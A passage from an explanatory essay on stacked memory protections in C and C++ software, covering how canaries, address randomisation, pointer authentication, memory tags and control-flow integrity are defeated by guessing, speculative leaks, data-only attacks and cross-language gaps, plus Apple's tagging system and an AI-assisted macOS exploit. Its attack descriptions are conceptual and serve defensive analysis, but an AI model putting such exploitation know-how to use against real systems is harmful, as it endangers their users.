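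Brad, a contributor to the security mailing list Dailydave, objected that the 216-second figure depended on Apache allowing 150 simultaneous connections, which other server programs would not do. The objection to the timing is fair, and Shacham and colleagues report that this setting, Apache's default, limited the speed of the attack. But the number of guesses would be the same, and at one per second, 32,768 guesses would still take only about nine hours.

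Shacham and colleagues show that choosing a new layout after every crash at most doubles the average number of guesses, to 65,536, because its only effect on guessing is that the attacker can no longer rule out values that have already failed. It helps more against leaks, since a leaked layout soon becomes out of date.

Renewing a secret helps far more when it stops an attacker from guessing two secrets separately. In *On the effectiveness of NX, SSP, RenewSSP and ASLR*, Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll (2014) calculated how long canaries and address randomisation would withstand attack together. If a canary has *c* possible values and the layout has *r*, the defender's best case is that an attacker must search *c* × *r* combinations. Servers come close to this if they reload the program for every connection, as the remote login software SSH does, because both secrets then change each time. On servers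 like Apache, an attacker can find the canary first and then the layout, which takes at most *c* + *r* guesses.

Some overflows also let an attacker confirm the canary one byte at a time. Guessing a 64-bit canary with seven random bytes then takes at most 1,792 attempts (7 × 256) instead of 2⁵⁶.

Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll recommend a modified canary, RenewSSP, that changes in every child process. The layout stays the same, but the attacker can no longer test it separately, because almost every attempt fails on the canary whether the guessed layout is right or wrong. The table gives their estimates for a server like Apache that receives 1,000 guesses a second, assuming 8 bits of layout randomness on 32-bit systems and 28 bits on 64-bit systems.

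| Canary | Time to break in, 32-bit | Time to break in, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every child process | under 5 hours at most | 2.3 million years at most |
| Same, and the attacker can confirm it byte by byte | about 1 second at most | about 3 days at most |
| New in every child process | 34 days for an even chance | over 400 trillion years for an even chance |

For a secret of the same length, an attack on a 64-bit system can therefore take millions of years or three days, depending on whether a flaw lets the attacker test the secret in pieces. These calculations leave out leaks that need a second flaw. RenewSSP would not stop an attacker who reads the canary and uses it within the same process.

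Different programs can share a secret too. Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll reported in 2014 that all Android applications were children of one parent process and had the same canary and memory layout. A malicious app therefore already had both values for every other app, so the two protections were almost useless against it.

The developers of the Linux randomisation system suggested pairing it with a program that watches for crashes. Shacham and colleagues doubted this would work. An administrator could hardly diagnose an attack within 216 seconds, and if the program shut the server down, attackers would have an easy way to take the site offline. If the program reacted only to ten crashes in a minute, an attacker could make nine guesses a minute without triggering it.

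At nine guesses a minute, finding a 16-bit secret takes about two and a half days on average. Finding a 40-bit secret, which Shacham and colleagues considered realistic on 64-bit machines, would take more than 100,000 years. Limiting the rate of guesses therefore gives little protection unless the secret is large.

### Leaks through the processor

Authentication codes and memory tags are short, so they depend heavily on wrong guesses crashing the program. Speculative execution can remove that deterrent. Modern processors save time by starting instructions before they know whether the program will need them, and discard the results if it doesn't. A wrong guess in this discarded work causes no crash, but the work can leave traces in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker who measures how quickly memory responds may be able to tell from these traces whether the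 guess was right.

Iravani and colleagues write that PACMAN, an attack of this kind on pointer authentication, could find a valid code on an Apple M1 chip in about three minutes. The attack broke the assumption that an attacker must risk a crash to test a guess, and it did not need the key.

Google's Project Zero security team had searched for a similar leak in memory tagging and found none. Two academic groups then found one independently. *Sticky Tags* (Gorter, Kroes and colleagues, 2024) showed on a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Google Pixel 8 Pro that an attacker could tell whether a pointer's tag matched the memory's tag. *TikTag* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could recover tags on Pixel 8 phones in under four seconds with more than 95% success, and that the leak could defeat tag-based protections in the Chrome browser and the Linux kernel. With the leak, an attacker's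 chance of getting past a random tag rose from one in sixteen to near certainty.

Tags can also leak in more ordinary ways. *Beyond Tag Collision* (2025) describes how web servers and browsers that restart crashed worker processes let an attacker learn tags by trial and error. Shacham and colleagues found the same weakness in Apache. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) notes that a flaw that lets an attacker read memory can also reveal tags. An over-read might therefore expose a canary, an address and a tag together.

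Android and Chrome responded differently to Kim and colleagues' findings. Android's security team accepted that the Pixel 8 had a hardware flaw, decided to address it in Android's tag-based defence and paid a bounty. Chrome's team chose not to fix the problem, because the sandbox around the browser's JavaScript engine was never meant to keep memory contents or tags confidential. Kim and colleagues partly accepted this, since Chrome did not turn on its tag-based defence by default. If it did, that defence would depend on secrecy that the sandbox was not designed to provide.

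Speculative execution is a second common cause of failure, and it can weaken these protections even when the program has no ordinary flaw that reveals memory. *DualGuard* (Dang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attacks that used it against address randomisation, pointer authentication and memory tags, and one aimed at canaries. Four protections that look separate in the software can therefore fail because of one feature of the chip.

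### What the repairs fixed

Larger secrets mainly protect against guessing. The move from 32-bit to 64-bit machines made randomised addresses harder to guess. For pointers, Iravani and colleagues propose encrypting all 64 bits instead of adding a short code to the spare ones, which raises the number of possibilities from at most 2¹⁶ to 2⁶⁴. Their prototype ran about as fast as pointer authentication, but it still needs a secret key, which they assume the hardware and the kernel keep safe.

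Arm instead addressed the PACMAN problem with a newer processor feature that makes successful and failed checks look the same from outside, so an attacker can no longer use the difference to test guesses. Iravani and colleagues object that, with this feature, a forged pointer can still work during speculative execution, even though the processor later discards the results.

Execute-only memory can limit what a leak reveals. It lets a program run its code but not read it, so an attacker cannot search the code for useful fragments. Canaries and stored addresses remain readable, however, because execute-only memory covers only code.

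Designers of new kinds of hardware can also repeat old mistakes about secrecy. *PIMROP* (2026) tested a canary on commercial chips that process data inside the memory itself. Even when the researchers placed the canary correctly, it failed because its value was not secret. They note that a random value for each launch would block their attack, but the canary would still sit at a fixed address, and nothing would stop a program from reading it.

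Adding a defence against speculative leaks to a memory-safety defence does not always help, because the two can interfere with each other. Dang and colleagues found that Baggy, a bounds checker that checks that accesses stay within their allotted memory, is unsafe in combination with a common defence against speculative leaks, whichever is added first. If Baggy is added second, its checks introduce new decisions that the processor can get wrong while speculating. If Baggy is added first, it relies on a hardware check of invalid addresses that speculation can bypass and that the other defence does not protect. They prove that two sound defences can be combined safely if the one added second creates no new errors of the kind the first was meant to prevent.

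Gorter and colleagues removed the need for a secret. Their system, StickyTags, assigns memory tags in a fixed, public order, so an object never has the same tag as any of the 15 slots on either side of it. An overflow that stays within that distance always hits the wrong tag, even if the attacker knows the tags. The smallest objects have 240 bytes of protection in each direction, and larger objects have proportionally more. StickyTags slowed a standard set of test programs by about 4% on average and fully stopped seven of the eight real overflow flaws in the evaluation.

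However, StickyTags protects against a narrower range of memory errors than random tags do. Random tags have a 15 in 16 chance of catching many kinds of memory error, as long as they stay secret. StickyTags always catches overflows up to a fixed distance, but it can miss an access that lands further away, because the tag there may match. It is also not designed to catch pointers to memory the program has already released.

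Secrets can still be useful alongside protections that do not need them. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (2025) calls pointer randomisation "a formidable barrier" when developers add it to three other kinds of protection, including control-flow integrity. If those other protections work without secrets, a leak defeats only the randomisation.

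## Attack routes that no memory protection covers

An attack that takes a route no protection covers can succeed without any leaked secret, even when every protection works as designed. Defenders of C and C++ programs have closed several such routes since the late 1990s, and each time attackers have moved to another.

### From injected code to altered data

Early attacks that exploited memory errors usually injected code. The Morris worm of 1988 sent a short piece of machine code to fingerd, a network service, along with enough extra data to overwrite a return address. The service then jumped to the injected code, which opened a remote command line for the attacker (Ye and Hu, 2025, *Too Subtle to Notice*).

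Non-executable memory stops attackers from running code they have injected into a program's memory. In its full form, it allows a page of memory to be writable or executable, but never both. It barely slows programs, and nearly all modern computers have it. It limits where a program's code can come from, but not the order in which the program runs the code it already has.

Attackers therefore began to reuse existing code. They overwrote a return address with the address of a function already in the program, or chained small fragments of existing code to build the operations they wanted. Every instruction that ran came from executable memory, so the protection did not block it. Ye and Hu write that modern exploits often reuse just enough code to disable the protection, then run injected code as attackers did decades ago.

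Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005), in *Control-Flow Integrity*, proposed also restricting the order in which a program's instructions run, known as its control flow. Most jumps between instructions have a fixed destination. The rest take their destination from memory, for example from a return address or a function pointer (the stored address of a function), and attackers redirect these jumps. Under control-flow integrity, a tool analyses the program in advance to work out where each of these jumps may go. It places a label at every permitted destination and a check before every such jump, and the program stops if the label is wrong. For example, a sorting routine might need to call either a "less than" or a "greater than" function. Both functions carry the same label, and the routine can call only functions with that label.

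Control-flow integrity does not depend on a secret. Abadi and colleagues designed it to hold even if an attacker has full control of a program's data, and proved that it does on a simplified model of a processor. Szekeres and colleagues point out that it requires non-executable memory, because attackers could otherwise write their own code with a valid label in front. Abadi and colleagues warned that it was "not a panacea", since it does not prevent attacks that keep to the permitted jumps.

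Some attacks can stay within the rules of control-flow integrity because it permits too many calls. It usually can't determine exactly which functions a pointer may refer to, so it allows every function that might be legitimate. Many of the more practical versions give the same label to all functions that a program could call through a pointer. An attacker can then call whole functions in an order the programmer never intended.

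Even a perfectly precise tool would not stop data-only attacks, which change the data a program uses to make decisions and leave its jumps alone. In an example from Szekeres and colleagues, a program stores whether the user is an administrator as true or false. An overflow changes false to true, and the program's check then grants the attacker administrator rights, even though no injected code has run and every jump was permitted.

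In 2005, the year control-flow integrity was published, Chen, Xu and colleagues showed in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* that such attacks work on real file transfer, remote login and web servers with known flaws. One attack changed a file server's stored copy of a user's ID number to zero, the number of the root account, which has full control of the system. The server then kept its root privileges when it should have dropped them, so the attacker could download or replace any file. In every case, the attacker gained as much as they would have by redirecting the program through the same flaw.

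Chen and colleagues suspected that attackers rarely used data-only attacks because redirecting a program was easier and required less knowledge of the program. They predicted that attackers would have a reason to switch once control-flow protections blocked redirection. Data-only attacks have become popular among researchers, at least, and Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, attributes this to the growing number of defences against hijacking. Researchers have also shown that these attacks can be Turing-complete, meaning an attacker can make a suitable program carry out any computation without redirecting any protected jump.

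A defence against altered data has existed since 2006, when Castro, Costa and Harris published *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity*. Before the program uses a value, it checks that the last instruction to write that value was one the source code allows. In the administrator example, the check would detect that the overflow, not the login code, had written "true". But Szekeres and colleagues estimated that data-flow integrity makes programs take two to three times as long to run, whereas canaries, non-executable memory and address randomisation each add less than 10% to the running time. In 2014, those three were the only defences that developers used widely. In *SoK: On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice* (2024), Becker, Hollick and Classen still found that too few devices had even control-flow integrity.

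### Attack routes as a graph

*SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) uses a graph to look for unguarded routes before attackers find them. Each point in the graph is a capability an attacker might gain, such as being able to write to memory or knowing where code is located. Each link is an action that leads from one capability to another. Defences remove links, and the graph then shows whether the attacker can still reach a goal.

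Suppose an attacker can already overwrite part of a program's memory and wants to read a confidential file. The attacker could do this by running injected code, redirecting the program to existing code, or changing a stored permission. One protection blocks injected code 99% of the time, and another blocks redirection 99% of the time, but nothing protects the stored permission. Multiplying the two failure rates would suggest that the attack succeeds only 0.01% of the time, yet the attacker can read the file simply by changing the permission.

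The attacker needs only one of these routes, and changing the stored permission works every time. Raising both protections to 99.99% would not alter that. The multiplication rule's failure rate of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, would be right if the attacker had to get past both protections and they failed independently.

The rule would be wrong for this graph even if a third protection fully secured the permission, because an attacker could try injection and then redirection. If the two attempts succeed or fail independently, at least one works about 2% of the time (1 − 0.99²), which is about 200 times the rate the rule gives.

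Measuring the joint miss rate would reveal the unguarded route only if the test included attacks on it. Suppose half the attacks in a test inject code and half redirect the program. Each protection misses 1% of the kind it guards against and all of the other kind, or 50.5% overall. If the protections failed independently, 25.5% of the attacks would get past both, but only 1% do. The protections therefore seem to have weaknesses that hardly overlap. The test provides no information about the stored permission, because none of the attacks targeted it.

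The full graph has more than 50 links that a defence could remove, and some links require several capabilities at once. To overwrite a function pointer usefully, for example, an attacker may need to know both where the pointer is and which address to put there. The graph also has loops, because an attacker who corrupts one pointer can use it to cause further memory errors, and each round may bring new capabilities.

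For each of 40 representative defences, Jacobs and colleagues recorded the links it removes and the other protections its designers assumed were in place. A program then starts with what every attacker has, some input to the software and some ordinary memory, and keeps adding any capability whose requirements the attacker now meets. When it can add no more, it checks whether the attacker has reached one of three goals: disclosing information, violating access control, or making the software perform arbitrary computations. A defence is fragile in its design if the attacker still reaches a goal when all its designers' assumptions hold.

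### What the graph found in known defences

Defences that act early, by preventing or catching invalid pointers, mostly worked as designed. The exception was a faster mode of SoftBound, a bounds checker, that checks writes but not reads. A program that reads from the wrong place may load the wrong function pointer and follow it, yet a whole line of research had assumed that attackers who can't write out of bounds can't corrupt anything. *Not Quite Write* (Jacobs and Volckaert, 2024) had described four ways around such checkers, and the graph program found all four automatically.

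This evidence is limited because two of the people who built the graph had also written the 2024 paper, and they drew the graph's links from published attacks, including those in that paper. The test shows that the graph can be used to rediscover known attacks from general rules, which is useful when someone proposes a new defence with an old gap, but not that it would have exposed the gap before 2024.

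A lighter version of code-pointer integrity also left an attack route open. The full version protects the function addresses stored in memory and every pointer that leads to them. The lighter version protects only the addresses, so on the graph an attacker could defeat it by substituting one valid function address for another.

An attacker can also defeat a defence by substitution, without learning its secret. Readactor++ randomises the location of code and replaces each function address in memory with an opaque identifier, so that reading memory no longer reveals the location. An attacker can copy an identifier elsewhere without knowing which address it stands for, and the program will then call that function at the wrong moment. Jacobs and colleagues found that defenders can block this attack only if they also randomise the layout of the data and stop data addresses from leaking.

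A few defences closed every route on the graph on their own, including data-flow integrity and Safe Rust, the part of the Rust language in which the compiler rules out memory errors. But data-flow integrity is slow, and Rust requires developers to rewrite their code. Bounds checking for existing C and C++ code would close many routes early, but Jacobs, Ramponi and colleagues report in *N00B* that decades of research have not brought its slowdown much below 50%. Developers therefore stack narrower protections with less overhead, and they need to know which routes the whole set leaves open.

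Layers in such a stack often depend on each other. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by removing non-executable memory and read-only code, two protections that current graphics processors (GPUs) lack. This made all the defences against control-flow hijacking fragile, including control-flow integrity. These defences guard the pointers that lead to code, but on a GPU an attacker can overwrite the code itself. Data-flow integrity and the defences that stop memory errors early were unaffected. A control-flow defence moved from an ordinary processor to a GPU would therefore lose its guarantee.

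### Safe code next to protected code

A stack can also have a gap that none of its layers has alone. Many developers, including Firefox's, are replacing C and C++ with Rust one component at a time, so old and new code run in the same program and share its memory. If the old code has control-flow integrity, both parts seem safe from hijacking.

*Cross-Language Attacks* (Mergendahl, Burow and Okhravi, 2022) explains why a program that combines Rust with C code protected by control-flow integrity may be open to hijacking, even though each part is protected on its own. Hijacking takes two steps: the attacker corrupts a function pointer, and the program then follows it. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent the corruption, but it checks the pointer before the program follows it. Rust prevents the corruption, so its designers saw no need for the check. In a mixed program, an error in the C code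 can corrupt a function pointer that belongs to the Rust code, which then follows it unchecked.

| Part of the program | Can the attacker corrupt a function pointer? | Will the program follow it unchecked? |
|---|---|---|
| C with control-flow integrity | Yes | No |
| Rust alone | No | Yes |
| Both in one program | Yes, through the C code | Yes, in the Rust code |

Mergendahl and colleagues examined how Rust code interacts with C and C++ code in Firefox. About 27% of the browser's functions were in Rust, and 53% of the places that call a Rust function were in C or C++ code. More than half of all calls made by Rust code took their destination from a pointer. These figures are rough, because the researchers inferred each function's language from its name and analysed a build without the usual optimisations. The figures also count opportunities for an attack rather than exploitable flaws.

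Papaevripides and Athanasopoulos (2020) provide stronger evidence in *Exploiting Mixed Binaries*, with a working demonstration. Starting from a publicly known Firefox vulnerability, they used the browser's Rust code to bypass control-flow integrity in its C++ code. Their method was simpler than the best existing attacks on control-flow integrity. They also tried to bypass SafeStack, which moves return addresses to a separate region of memory, but this required code patterns they considered unlikely in real software. Adding Rust therefore undermined control-flow integrity but left SafeStack mostly intact, although both protect against hijacking.

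Rewriting a component in Rust also removes its memory errors, so a partly rewritten program may still be safer overall. Mergendahl and colleagues warn only that gradual adoption can harm security unless developers take great care.

One repair is to give the Rust code the same checks as the C code. *improve-c-types-for-cross-language-cfi*, a draft proposal from 2022, would have the Rust compiler describe C types so that control-flow integrity can check function pointers passed between the languages. Mergendahl and colleagues consider such checks worthwhile but say the checks don't fix the underlying problem. As long as the languages share memory, faulty C code can break Rust's other guarantees too. Running each language in a separate process would prevent that, but the researchers expect it to be impractical for most programs.

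Two safe languages can also undermine each other's protections when used in the same program. Rust releases memory based on which part of the program owns it, while Go uses a garbage collector, which periodically frees memory that the program no longer needs. As a result, one language may release memory that the other is still using.

Jacobs and colleagues used their graph to check how common such mismatches are. When they combined Rust with one of the strongest forms of control-flow integrity in use, the route to hijacking reappeared. They then found 55 sets of early defences, drawn from 14 defences and with none of them unnecessary to its set, that would close every route in C code on its own. Only four of these sets still closed every route when the C code shared a program with Rust.

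Those four sets prevent pointers from ever becoming invalid. Each of the other 51 includes at least one defence that allows invalid pointers and stops the program only when it tries to use one. This works within C, where every use is checked, but if the C code passes an invalid pointer to Rust, the Rust code uses it without a check. The count assumes that the two languages' memory is not isolated, so some of the 51 could work if it were.

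### Layers that misread or disable each other

Two protections can also conflict because they represent the same thing differently. Bounds checkers come in two main kinds. A pointer-based checker records which piece of memory each pointer belongs to. It lets a pointer move outside that memory and raises an error only if the program uses it there. An object-based checker keeps its records with the pieces of memory and prevents pointers from moving outside them.

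Jacobs and colleagues point out that a stray pointer can escape detection when it passes from pointer-based code to object-based code. Suppose the pointer belongs to a 16-byte buffer but has moved into the memory next to it. The pointer-based checker would have blocked any use of the pointer. The object-based checker looks up the address, finds a valid object there, and accepts the pointer. The program can then corrupt the neighbouring data, even though both checkers work as designed.

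Some memory management tools have a similar problem. They scan for pointers to check whether a block is still in use before the program reuses it. If the only pointer to a block temporarily points outside it, the scan attributes that pointer to a different block. The program may then give the original block to another part of its code while the first part is still using it.

Adding one protection can also disable another. Ye and Hu tested 21 tools that add security checks to programs, all from well-known companies or presented at leading research conferences. When they ran each tool on a simple program, 11 made the program's call stack executable, which removed a protection the program already had.

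The cause was an obscure default in the standard Linux build tools, which assume that a file of hand-written assembly code needs an executable stack unless the file contains a special marker. One file without the marker, even an empty one, makes the whole program's stack executable. Security tools often include assembly code, and their developers had forgotten the marker or hadn't known about it.

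The lost protection mattered most to tools that relied on it. ERIM, one of the eleven, uses a special processor instruction to divide a program's memory into compartments. If the stack is executable, an attacker may be able to inject that instruction and remove the divisions. All eleven tools also turned off Intel's hardware support for control-flow integrity, because their assembly files lacked a second marker. Three of them, themselves control-flow integrity tools, disabled further checks in the standard C library.

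Ordinary software had the same fault. A developer of CockroachDB, a commercial database, added an empty assembly file to make an optimisation work. The change passed code review, and nobody noticed the missing protection for four months because a program without it runs normally. The fault was discovered when the database failed to start on a system whose security policy forbids memory that is both writable and executable.

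A developer who multiplied the published failure rates of non-executable memory and one of these eleven tools would be calculating the failure rate of a combination of protections that did not exist. One tool's developers had fixed the problem before Ye and Hu reported it. The developers of the other ten confirmed it, and six of those tools had been repaired by the time the paper appeared.

### What the graph leaves out

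Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that no graph of this kind can be complete. They built theirs from published attacks, so if it shows no path to an attacker's goal, that means only that no known technique leads there. By their account, researchers took more than ten years to show that randomising code could not stop code reuse by itself, and a graph drawn during those years might have left out the step that gets around randomisation.

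The graph also treats each defence as either removing a link or leaving it intact, although many defences block an action only some of the time. For example, it counts StickyTags as a full defence against out-of-bounds access, despite StickyTags' limited range. It treats precise and imprecise versions of control-flow integrity in much the same way if they guard the same jumps. Jacobs and colleagues call such gaps edge fragility and leave them to future work because finding them requires tests on real programs.

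A tester can use a graph to list the attack routes, but needs measured failure rates to tell how well the layers on each route perform. With both, the best estimate of a stack's strength is its joint miss rate on the weakest route, since an informed attacker will choose that route.

People also have to enter each defence by hand, which leaves room for error. Many papers did not state all their assumptions, such as read-only code, so Jacobs and colleagues had to fill in the obvious ones themselves. The general graph also doesn't show which values in a particular program determine who gets access. Finding those values may be most of the work of planning a data-only attack. Chen and colleagues had to study each server's source code by hand to find them.

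The graph's links also don't show how much effort each step takes, so a goal marked as reachable might take an attacker an afternoon or several years to reach in a real program.

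## What stacked memory protections cost attackers

An attacker who could get past every layer in a stack may still not try, because the attack would cost more than the target is worth. This is the best argument for stacking layers whose failures are correlated, since each layer may still make an attack more expensive.

### Cost as a measure of protection

The cost of an attack includes skilled labor, equipment, the flaws attackers have to find or buy, and the risk that a failed attempt reveals the attack. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, an attacker who keeps trying spends *c*/*q* on average for each success. Making attempts ten times as expensive therefore raises this average tenfold, as does making them ten times less likely to succeed.

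Layers often add to the cost of an attack instead of multiplying it. Suppose each of two protections requires an attacker to find a different flaw, and each flaw takes $1 million of work to find. Getting past both protections costs $2 million, only twice as much as getting past one. Under the multiplication rule, a second layer that fails one time in 100 would improve protection by a factor of 100. If the two protections share a weakness, so that a single flaw gets past both, the second adds nothing to the cost.

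Attackers also pay most of the cost only once. An exploit keeps working until someone repairs a flaw it relies on. A $2 million exploit costs $100,000 per target if the attacker uses it on 20 people, and $1 per target on two million. High development costs therefore protect people best when an attacker can't use an exploit widely without someone noticing.

### Apple's combined protection

In September 2025, Apple introduced a set of memory protections for the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. The protections are always on and cover the kernel and more than 70 other processes. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* says the goal is to make mercenary spyware far more expensive to develop and maintain. Such spyware, historically associated with governments, targets a small number of people with exploit chains that cost millions of dollars. The known chains all exploit memory errors. Apple calls these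 errors interchangeable because when it fixes one, an attacker can usually swap in another and keep the rest of the chain.

Memory Integrity Enforcement begins with the allocators, the software that places objects in memory. Apple's allocators group objects by type, so an attacker who corrupts memory has trouble reaching an object of a more useful type. But the allocators separate groups only by whole pages of memory, which are 16 kilobytes on an iPhone, so they can't protect small objects in the same group from one another.

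Memory tags fill this gap. The allocator gives neighbouring objects different tags and changes an object's tag when it reuses the memory, so overflowing into the next object or using a stale pointer to released memory causes a tag mismatch. Apple rejected a faster tagging mode that reports errors late, because the delay gives an attacker time to act. It also worked with Arm to fix a weakness in the original design, which did not check access to untagged memory such as a program's global variables.

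Apple uses tags mainly where the allocators are weak, which also saves processing time. Littlewood and Strigini would call this tailored diversity. However, the allocators and the tags both rely on attackers being unable to read certain kernel data, so leaking that data could weaken both.

Apple therefore added protections for the secrets themselves. A separate monitor guards the allocator's records and the stored tags even if an attacker has compromised the kernel. Apple also designed its chips so that tag values cannot influence speculative execution, the source of the tag leaks on Google's Pixel phones. The usual defences against another speculative leak, Spectre variant 1, slow a processor too much, so Apple made the leak harder to use rather than eliminating it. Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need at least 25 vulnerable code sequences for a 95% "exploitability rate",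 unless one of the sequences happened to be related to the flaw being exploited.

### Five years of attacks by Apple's own team

Apple's internal attack team worked on the system from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips. The team tried to make real exploit chains used against Apple's devices work with the new protections on. Because attackers would adapt, the team also chose recent flaws that seemed most likely to survive the protections and listed every way to exploit them.

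Apple reports that even with substantial effort, it "could not rebuild any of these chains." A chart of six of the chains marks the steps at which the allocators, the tags or both stop the attack. Swapping in new flaws did not help, because the protections had removed steps that the chains needed regardless of the starting flaw. Some errors still get past the protections, such as an overflow within a single object, but Apple says these are extremely rare and seldom sufficient for a complete attack.

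The test is valuable because it ran whole attacks against all the protections together, rather than testing the allocators and tags separately. It also suggests that the protections can add more work for attackers than finding one extra flaw. Attackers run into the protections early, while they can still do little. If one step of a chain then breaks, most of the other parts are useless and attackers have to start again with new flaws.

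Still, Apple was testing its own product, and it gives no figure for the increase in attackers' costs, which might have doubled or risen a hundredfold. The team's failure to rebuild an exploit chain also doesn't rule out that another team could succeed with a different flaw, and Apple says that perfect security does not exist.

### A new exploit in a week

Another team soon found such flaws on a Mac. Apple had extended the protections to the M5 chip in its latest MacBooks, and in May 2026 the small security company Calif announced what it believed to be the first public macOS kernel exploit on that hardware. Daring Fireball, a blog about Apple, covered the announcement in *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) on 14 May, the day the news appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*.

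The exploit started from an ordinary user account and gained root access on a machine with the kernel protections switched on. It combined two flaws. Because it was data-only, it avoided the protections that guard a program's jumps, but it still had to corrupt memory in a way that the allocators and tags did not stop.

Bruce Dang of Calif found the flaws on 25 April. Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later, Josh Maine built the tools, and the exploit worked by 1 May. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit. Calif says the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but that getting past a new protection took human expertise.

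Comparing Calif's six days with Apple's five years understates what the exploit required, because the six days cover only the time from discovering the flaws to having a working exploit. They exclude Calif's earlier work on how AI could help build exploits that survive memory tagging, as well as everything the experts already knew. Calif calls the discovery accidental, so another search might take much longer.

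Calif's success does not contradict Apple's finding either, because Apple asked whether its team could adapt older chains, mainly from iPhones, while Calif built a new exploit for a Mac. The exploit also requires an attacker who can already run programs on the Mac. Someone attacking from outside would probably need at least one more flaw to get that far, so Calif's week of work covers only the last part of a full attack. Calif's exploit does show that usable flaws remained, and that a few experts with a good model could turn two of them into full control within days.

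Calif withheld the details until Apple had fixed the flaws. On 27 July, Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) described the two flaws and said that macOS 26.6 fixed them. They planned to present the exploit at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and publish a full report afterwards. That report is not among the August and September entries in Calif's list of its Apple research, which runs to 30 September 2026.

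The July post also invited others to build their own exploit from the two flaws. Suiche (2026), in *Calif MIE, Part I*, describes an AI agent running on the model Kimi K3 that spent five days trying to do so on a version of macOS that still had the flaws. The agent made progress but did not gain root access. A single attempt is weak evidence, but it fits Calif's account that finding the flaws was easier than getting past the protections, where human experts contributed most.

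### Google's counts of exploited flaws

If stacked protections make attacks harder, attackers might exploit fewer flaws in well-protected products. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google tracked 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Google defines zero-days as flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. The totals show no clear trend, but attackers have changed what they exploit.

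Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days counted in 2025, a historic low and far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Zero-days in phones fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025. Those in products that organisations use, such as firewalls and business software, rose from 36 in 2024 to 43 in 2025, a record 48% of the total.

Charrier and colleagues take the fall in browser attacks as a sign that stronger browser defences are working. They add that attackers have become better at hiding, which may also have lowered the number detected.

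Exploit chains make the phone figures especially hard to interpret, because each flaw in a chain adds one to the count. Several chains that researchers found in 2025 used three or more flaws. Suppose attackers carry out 30 attacks a year, each using two different flaws that no other attack uses, for a total of 60 zero-days. A new protection then forces them to use three flaws per attack, and they abandon ten of the attacks. The remaining 20 still use 60 zero-days, so the count stays the same even though the protection prevented ten attacks and made the others harder.

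Some of the rise from 9 to 15 may also reflect better investigation rather than more attacks. Researchers recovered more complete chains in 2025 than in earlier years, when they sometimes found only one of several flaws.

Other attackers needed only one flaw because they wanted less than full control. Charrier and colleagues describe malicious images, apparently sent over WhatsApp, that exploited a flaw in image-reading software on Samsung phones and exposed the stored photos and videos. The software had no control-flow integrity and no sandbox of its own, so the attackers had little to get past apart from address randomisation. Taking over the whole phone might have required a long chain of exploits, but the photos and videos may have been enough for surveillance. Defenders are concerned with the effort an attacker needs to get what they want, which can be far less than the effort needed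 for full control.

Every browser sandbox escape that Google examined from 2025 exploited part of the operating system or hardware underneath the sandbox, such as graphics software for a particular chip, rather than a general flaw in the sandbox itself.

### Stronger defences or different targets

The number of zero-days that Google records depends on how many attacks take place, how many new flaws each attack uses, and how many of those flaws people detect and disclose. The total alone doesn't show which of these changed or why attackers moved from one product to another. They may have left browsers because browser exploits became too expensive, because they found business products more attractive, or for both reasons.

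Attackers have several reasons to target business products. About half of the 43 business zero-days were in security and networking products, which often have wide access to an organisation's systems. Many devices at the edge of a network cannot run the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers, so intruders are harder to spot. Some common flaws in business products also let attackers run commands without corrupting memory, so memory protections don't stop them. Memory corruption accounted for only about 35% of the zero-days in 2025.

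Even if stronger browsers drove attackers away, their victims may not have gained much. An intruder who would have stolen a company's files through an employee's browser might now steal them through the company's firewall. Attacking the company would then cost nearly the same as before, even though attacking the browser had become more expensive. To measure the benefit, we would need to know what attackers were after and how much they spent to get it by any route.

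### Prices and the case for hardening old code

Market prices come closer to measuring cost. Companies buy and sell exploits, and *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* cites a sharp rise in the price of attacks that take over Apple's client software remotely. It also reports that such attacks have become significantly less common since Apple began deploying combined protections in 2019, and attributes the change partly to those protections.

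The combination of rarer attacks and higher prices suggests that defences made exploits harder to build. Richer buyers could also push prices up, but higher demand would normally lead to more attacks, while higher production costs would lead to fewer. This evidence is again limited because nobody can count the attacks that went undetected.

The paper uses Apple's experience to argue that developers should harden existing C and C++ code now, since rewriting the most important software in safer languages may take a decade or more. It proposes adding three kinds of protection to control-flow integrity:

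- Stack integrity keeps memory errors from altering a function's local variables and return address.
- Heap integrity sorts objects into separate regions of memory, much as Apple's allocators do.
- Pointer integrity makes pointers hard to forge or guess.

All four are already in large-scale use somewhere, but few developers combine them.

Control-flow integrity limits where calls can go, and stack integrity ensures that functions return to the right place with their local variables intact. Together they guarantee that a program runs as an orderly series of function calls, which neither can guarantee alone. This argument for combining them does not depend on independent failures. As with non-executable memory and address randomisation, the multiplication rule would not account for this benefit.

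The paper aims to stop remote attackers from gaining complete control in nearly all cases. This is a weaker goal than memory safety, and the paper acknowledges that attackers will still be able to change a program's behaviour. For instance, a browser's JavaScript engine is designed to run whatever instructions it receives, so an attacker may be able to corrupt those instructions without breaking any of the four protections. The paper also predicts that some flaws will defeat the combined protections and recommends that defenders prepare for this.

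The paper's evidence is the record of Apple's products and reasoning about how attacks work, with no experiment on the four protections together. Calif's exploit is mostly outside the paper's aim because it was local. But it was a data-only attack that ended with full control of the machine, so what the four protections still let attackers do can matter a great deal.

### When AI lowers the price of skill

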